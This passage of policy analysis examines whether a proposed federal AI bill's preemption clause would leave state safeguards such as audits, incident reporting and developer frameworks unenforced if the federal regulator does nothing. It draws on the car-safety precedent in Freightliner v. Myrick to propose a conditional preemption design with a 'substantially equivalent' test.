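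Nobody yet knows how well these provisions work. The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028. If Congress passed the July bill in 2027 and courts adopted the sponsors' reading of section 9, the audits would never take place, and Congress would lose a chance to see whether auditors find anything useful.

### If the federal regulator does nothing

Congress could preempt the states, and the Under Secretary could then issue no rules, set up no reporting channel and license no IVOs. For that case, the table compares section 9, as its sponsors read it, with a federal floor with the same federal duties.

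| Safeguard | Section 9 | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Federal duty begins after a year | Federal and state duties |
| Yearly compliance audit | Federal duty begins after a year | Federal duty, plus Illinois's from 2028 |
| Incident reports | No federal channel to receive them | Three states receive those that meet their narrower definition |
| IVO assessment | Never begins | Never begins |

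Under the July bill, developers would have to meet the framework and audit requirements even without regulations, so the bill would hold up better than critics of preemption might expect. But the states could not enforce their own versions of these requirements, and their attorneys general might be unable to opt in to enforcing the federal ones. Enforcement would then depend on the US Attorney General, who might be no more willing to act than the Under Secretary. A federal floor would let three other enforcers keep acting, but it would not replace the IVO assessments, since no state has anything like them.

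When Congress has expressly barred state laws, the bar usually stands even if regulators fail to replace those laws, so states could not count on courts to lift it. Federal car safety law avoids this problem by blocking a different state standard only while a federal standard on the same aspect of performance is "in effect". In *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995), accident victims sued truck makers for leaving out antilock brakes. A court had suspended the federal brake standard years earlier, and regulators had not restored it. The Supreme Court let the suits go ahead because there was no federal standard for the state claims to conflict with.

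An AI statute could copy this design. State incident-reporting duties would stop applying once a federal reporting system was running, and they would apply again if a later administration shut it down or a court struck down its rules. Developers that wanted a single national rule would have a reason to press the Under Secretary to finish one.

A hostile Under Secretary could respond by issuing a very weak rule just to displace the states' laws. To prevent that, Congress could borrow the test the three states already use and require the federal rule to be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state duty it replaces. A state that thought the rule too weak could ask a court to decide, and could keep enforcing its own law in the meantime.
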